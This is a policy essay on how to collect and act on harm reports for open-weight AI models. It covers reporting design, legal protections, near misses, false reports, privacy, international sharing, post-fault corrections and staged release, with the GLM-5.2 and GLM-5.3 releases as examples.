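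Most people couldn't find the hash that identifies a model, and they shouldn't have to. The software that runs the model could fill in the hash, settings and version when the user presses a report button. Companies could be required to provide the identifier, but the public should be able to report without it. If making it compulsory doubled the share of reports that named the model but deterred half the people who would have reported, the chance of getting three usable reports would not improve.

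### Legal protection and near misses

Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from punishment if it reports promptly and has not been wilfully negligent. The safe harbour should not remove a victim's right to compensation, or companies could avoid paying for a harm by reporting it.

Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. Bommasani and colleagues describe how AI companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and mention an open letter in which over 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour. Researchers face less risk with open-weight models because a developer can't cut off someone who has already downloaded the model, though it could still sue over the licence. A developer's permission also can't protect researchers from criminal law, so only legislators or prosecutors can make it safe to test whether a model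 produces sexual images of children.

Confidentiality is usually better than full anonymity. Investigators often need to ask the reporter for the prompt or settings, which they can't do if nobody knows who sent the report. But Wei and Heim note that fear of exposure reduces reporting and can change which problems people mention. A reporting system could offer both options, and give anonymous reporters a code they can use to return and answer questions.

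With AI, a near miss might be a dangerous medical answer that the user recognised as wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If a model causes 100 near misses for every harm, it would cause 5,000 near misses alongside the 50 harms. Even if people reported only 1% of these near misses and named the model in a fifth of the reports, the intake would receive on average ten usable reports of near misses, compared with 0.6 of harms.

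Every wrong answer from a chatbot could count as a near miss, so a reporting system for AI would need to restrict the category to errors that could plausibly have caused death, serious injury or another listed harm. Reporting near misses should be voluntary, because nobody can check whether a company has failed to report an event that harmed no one.

### False reports and replies

A public reporting system is open to abuse. Dai and colleagues warn of "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a product with hostile ratings. A competitor might do the same to a model, or a political group might target a developer because of its nationality.

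Because the weights are open, an analyst can run the file named in a report and expose many invented faults. This check isn't possible when a victim doesn't know which model was involved, but whoever receives such a report shouldn't treat it as false.

When there are too many reports to check them all, an analyst can check a random sample. If 15 out of 20 are sound, the share of sound reports overall is probably between about 50% and 90%. That estimate is imprecise but good enough to distinguish a real problem from a campaign of fabrication. Paying only for reports that investigators later confirm, an option Dai and colleagues list, would be less risky than paying for every report.

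People who report should also hear what happened. The American consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues note that the regulator has made less use of the overall pattern of complaints, although academic researchers have found troubling trends in them. An AI intake could send a receipt, tell the person if it confirms the fault, and publish a list of confirmed faults by model. There is little evidence that this would increase reporting, since few patients say that a lack of feedback would stop them reporting again. But the published list would let outsiders see whether anyone acts on the reports.

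### Cost, avoidance, privacy and borders

A large company can afford staff to investigate reports, but a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model can't. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reporting systems need not require massive spending or new agencies. Three of the researchers behind Gailmard and colleagues' proposal wrote that brief, so it is not independent support, and the brief's summary gives no costs. A sensible compromise would be for the hub to provide one form for all the models it hosts, and to require only companies above a certain size to investigate reports.

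A second objection is that a duty to report known harms rewards companies for not finding out about them. Wei and Heim describe companies avoiding similar duties. When the American road safety regulator investigated defects, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. Some states excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. To prevent similar avoidance, a law could require an AI developer to keep a working reporting channel, check specified outside sources and publish the number of reports it receives. The law should not count a high number against a developer, because that would give developers a reason to discourage reports.

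Reports can also expose private information. A transcript may contain a user's medical history or another person's name. The software should never send a report automatically. Before sending one, it should show users exactly what the report contains and let them delete parts of it.

No national system can cover a model that a Chinese company develops, an American hub distributes and a Brazilian firm puts in its product. Countries could at least agree on a common report format and share confirmed faults. They have pooled reports on medicines since 1968, though their regulators often act differently on the same product. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that 39% of the products had been withdrawn in only one country and 9% worldwide.

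### What outsiders can do with the weights

Developers of open-weight models can reasonably reply that openness makes up for some of the lost visibility. Tse and colleagues argue that outside researchers can inspect a released model for flaws and check the developer's claims. These researchers can also study the model's internal workings, which an ordinary programming interface doesn't allow. They can therefore confirm a fault even if the developer won't admit it.

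CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software for cyberattacks. CAISI might have found the same fault through a hosted version, but other researchers who have the weights can repeat the tests even if Z.AI withdraws its service.

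Outside testing is most useful for faults that testers think to look for. It won't reveal that an employer has used a model to reject job applicants unfairly, or that somebody followed the model's advice and fell ill. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefits depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

### After a fault is confirmed

Drug regulators can order a product off the market, but withdrawals have often come years after the first report of harm. For medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, Onakpoya and colleagues searched for the first published report of the reaction responsible. The median gap between that report and the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from one to 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Earlier first reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals.

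The researchers measured these gaps by looking back for the first warning about drugs they already knew to be dangerous. That warning may have been a single weak case, so the gaps don't show that regulators ignored good evidence for six years. Case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals, so regulators often acted without waiting for a formal study.

Six years is a long time in AI. Most users will have moved to a newer model by then, although some old image models remain popular. A developer that confirms a fault can't recall private copies, but it has four main options:

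| Response | Whom it can help | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | People who read the model's page or gave contact details | Many users got the model from someone else |
| Ask hubs to remove copies | People who have not yet downloaded it | Private copies and other sites remain |
| Publish a corrected version | Hosts and users who install it | Installation is voluntary, and derivatives need their own correction |
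| Change the next release | Future users | Current users keep the fault |

Developers who correct a model should notify cloud hosts and application companies first, because each can replace the model for all its customers at once. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of a model's use ran through hosts that all installed the correction, and a quarter of the remaining use also switched, the correction would cover 70% of use (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). Developers should therefore know which companies host their models.

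Removing a model from a hub works better against obscure derivatives than against popular models, which have many copies. Partnership on AI notes that hubs can also make a model harder to find in searches, and that their penalties affect registered uploaders more than people who download models.

The right response also depends on who is at risk. Most users will want the correction if a model gives dangerous medical advice, but people who use a model to make fake sexual images will keep the old version, and others may learn from a public warning which version to look for. In the second case, the developer should contact hubs and hosts privately before publishing details, as software companies do with security flaws. It can then remove the capability from the next release.

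### Watching a model before releasing its weights

A developer has the most control just before it releases the weights. In a staged release, it first gives access to a few testers, then offers a hosted version, and publishes the weights last. Until then, it can see how people use the model, correct faults for everyone, and stop the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Tse and colleagues say that wider access through a programming interface followed. Z.AI then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

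Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote the framework that presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, so neither is a neutral judge of how well it worked. It is unclear what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed the model as a result.

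Experts can test for known dangers in two weeks, but that is probably too short for reports of harm to accumulate. Among the attacks that investigators traced to open-weight models, two became public within two weeks and the others took at least seven weeks. Vetted partners are also unlikely to use the model the way a teenager, a recruiter or a fraudster would.

A small test can miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in 3 of every 10,000 tasks, testers who run 10,000 tasks have a 5% chance of never seeing it. If people then use the model for 10 million tasks, the fault will occur about 3,000 times.

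A longer hosted stage before release, open to ordinary users and with a working report button, would let the developer compare user reports with a fuller count of dangerous answers. AI has lacked such a count. With users' consent, the developer could search a sample of logs for dangerous answers and see how many of them users had reported. If it found 200 and users had reported eight, the reporting rate for that kind of answer would be 4%. People who later download the model may behave differently, and the logs would not show who was hurt, but the developer would have measured its own users' reporting rate while it could still check the logs.
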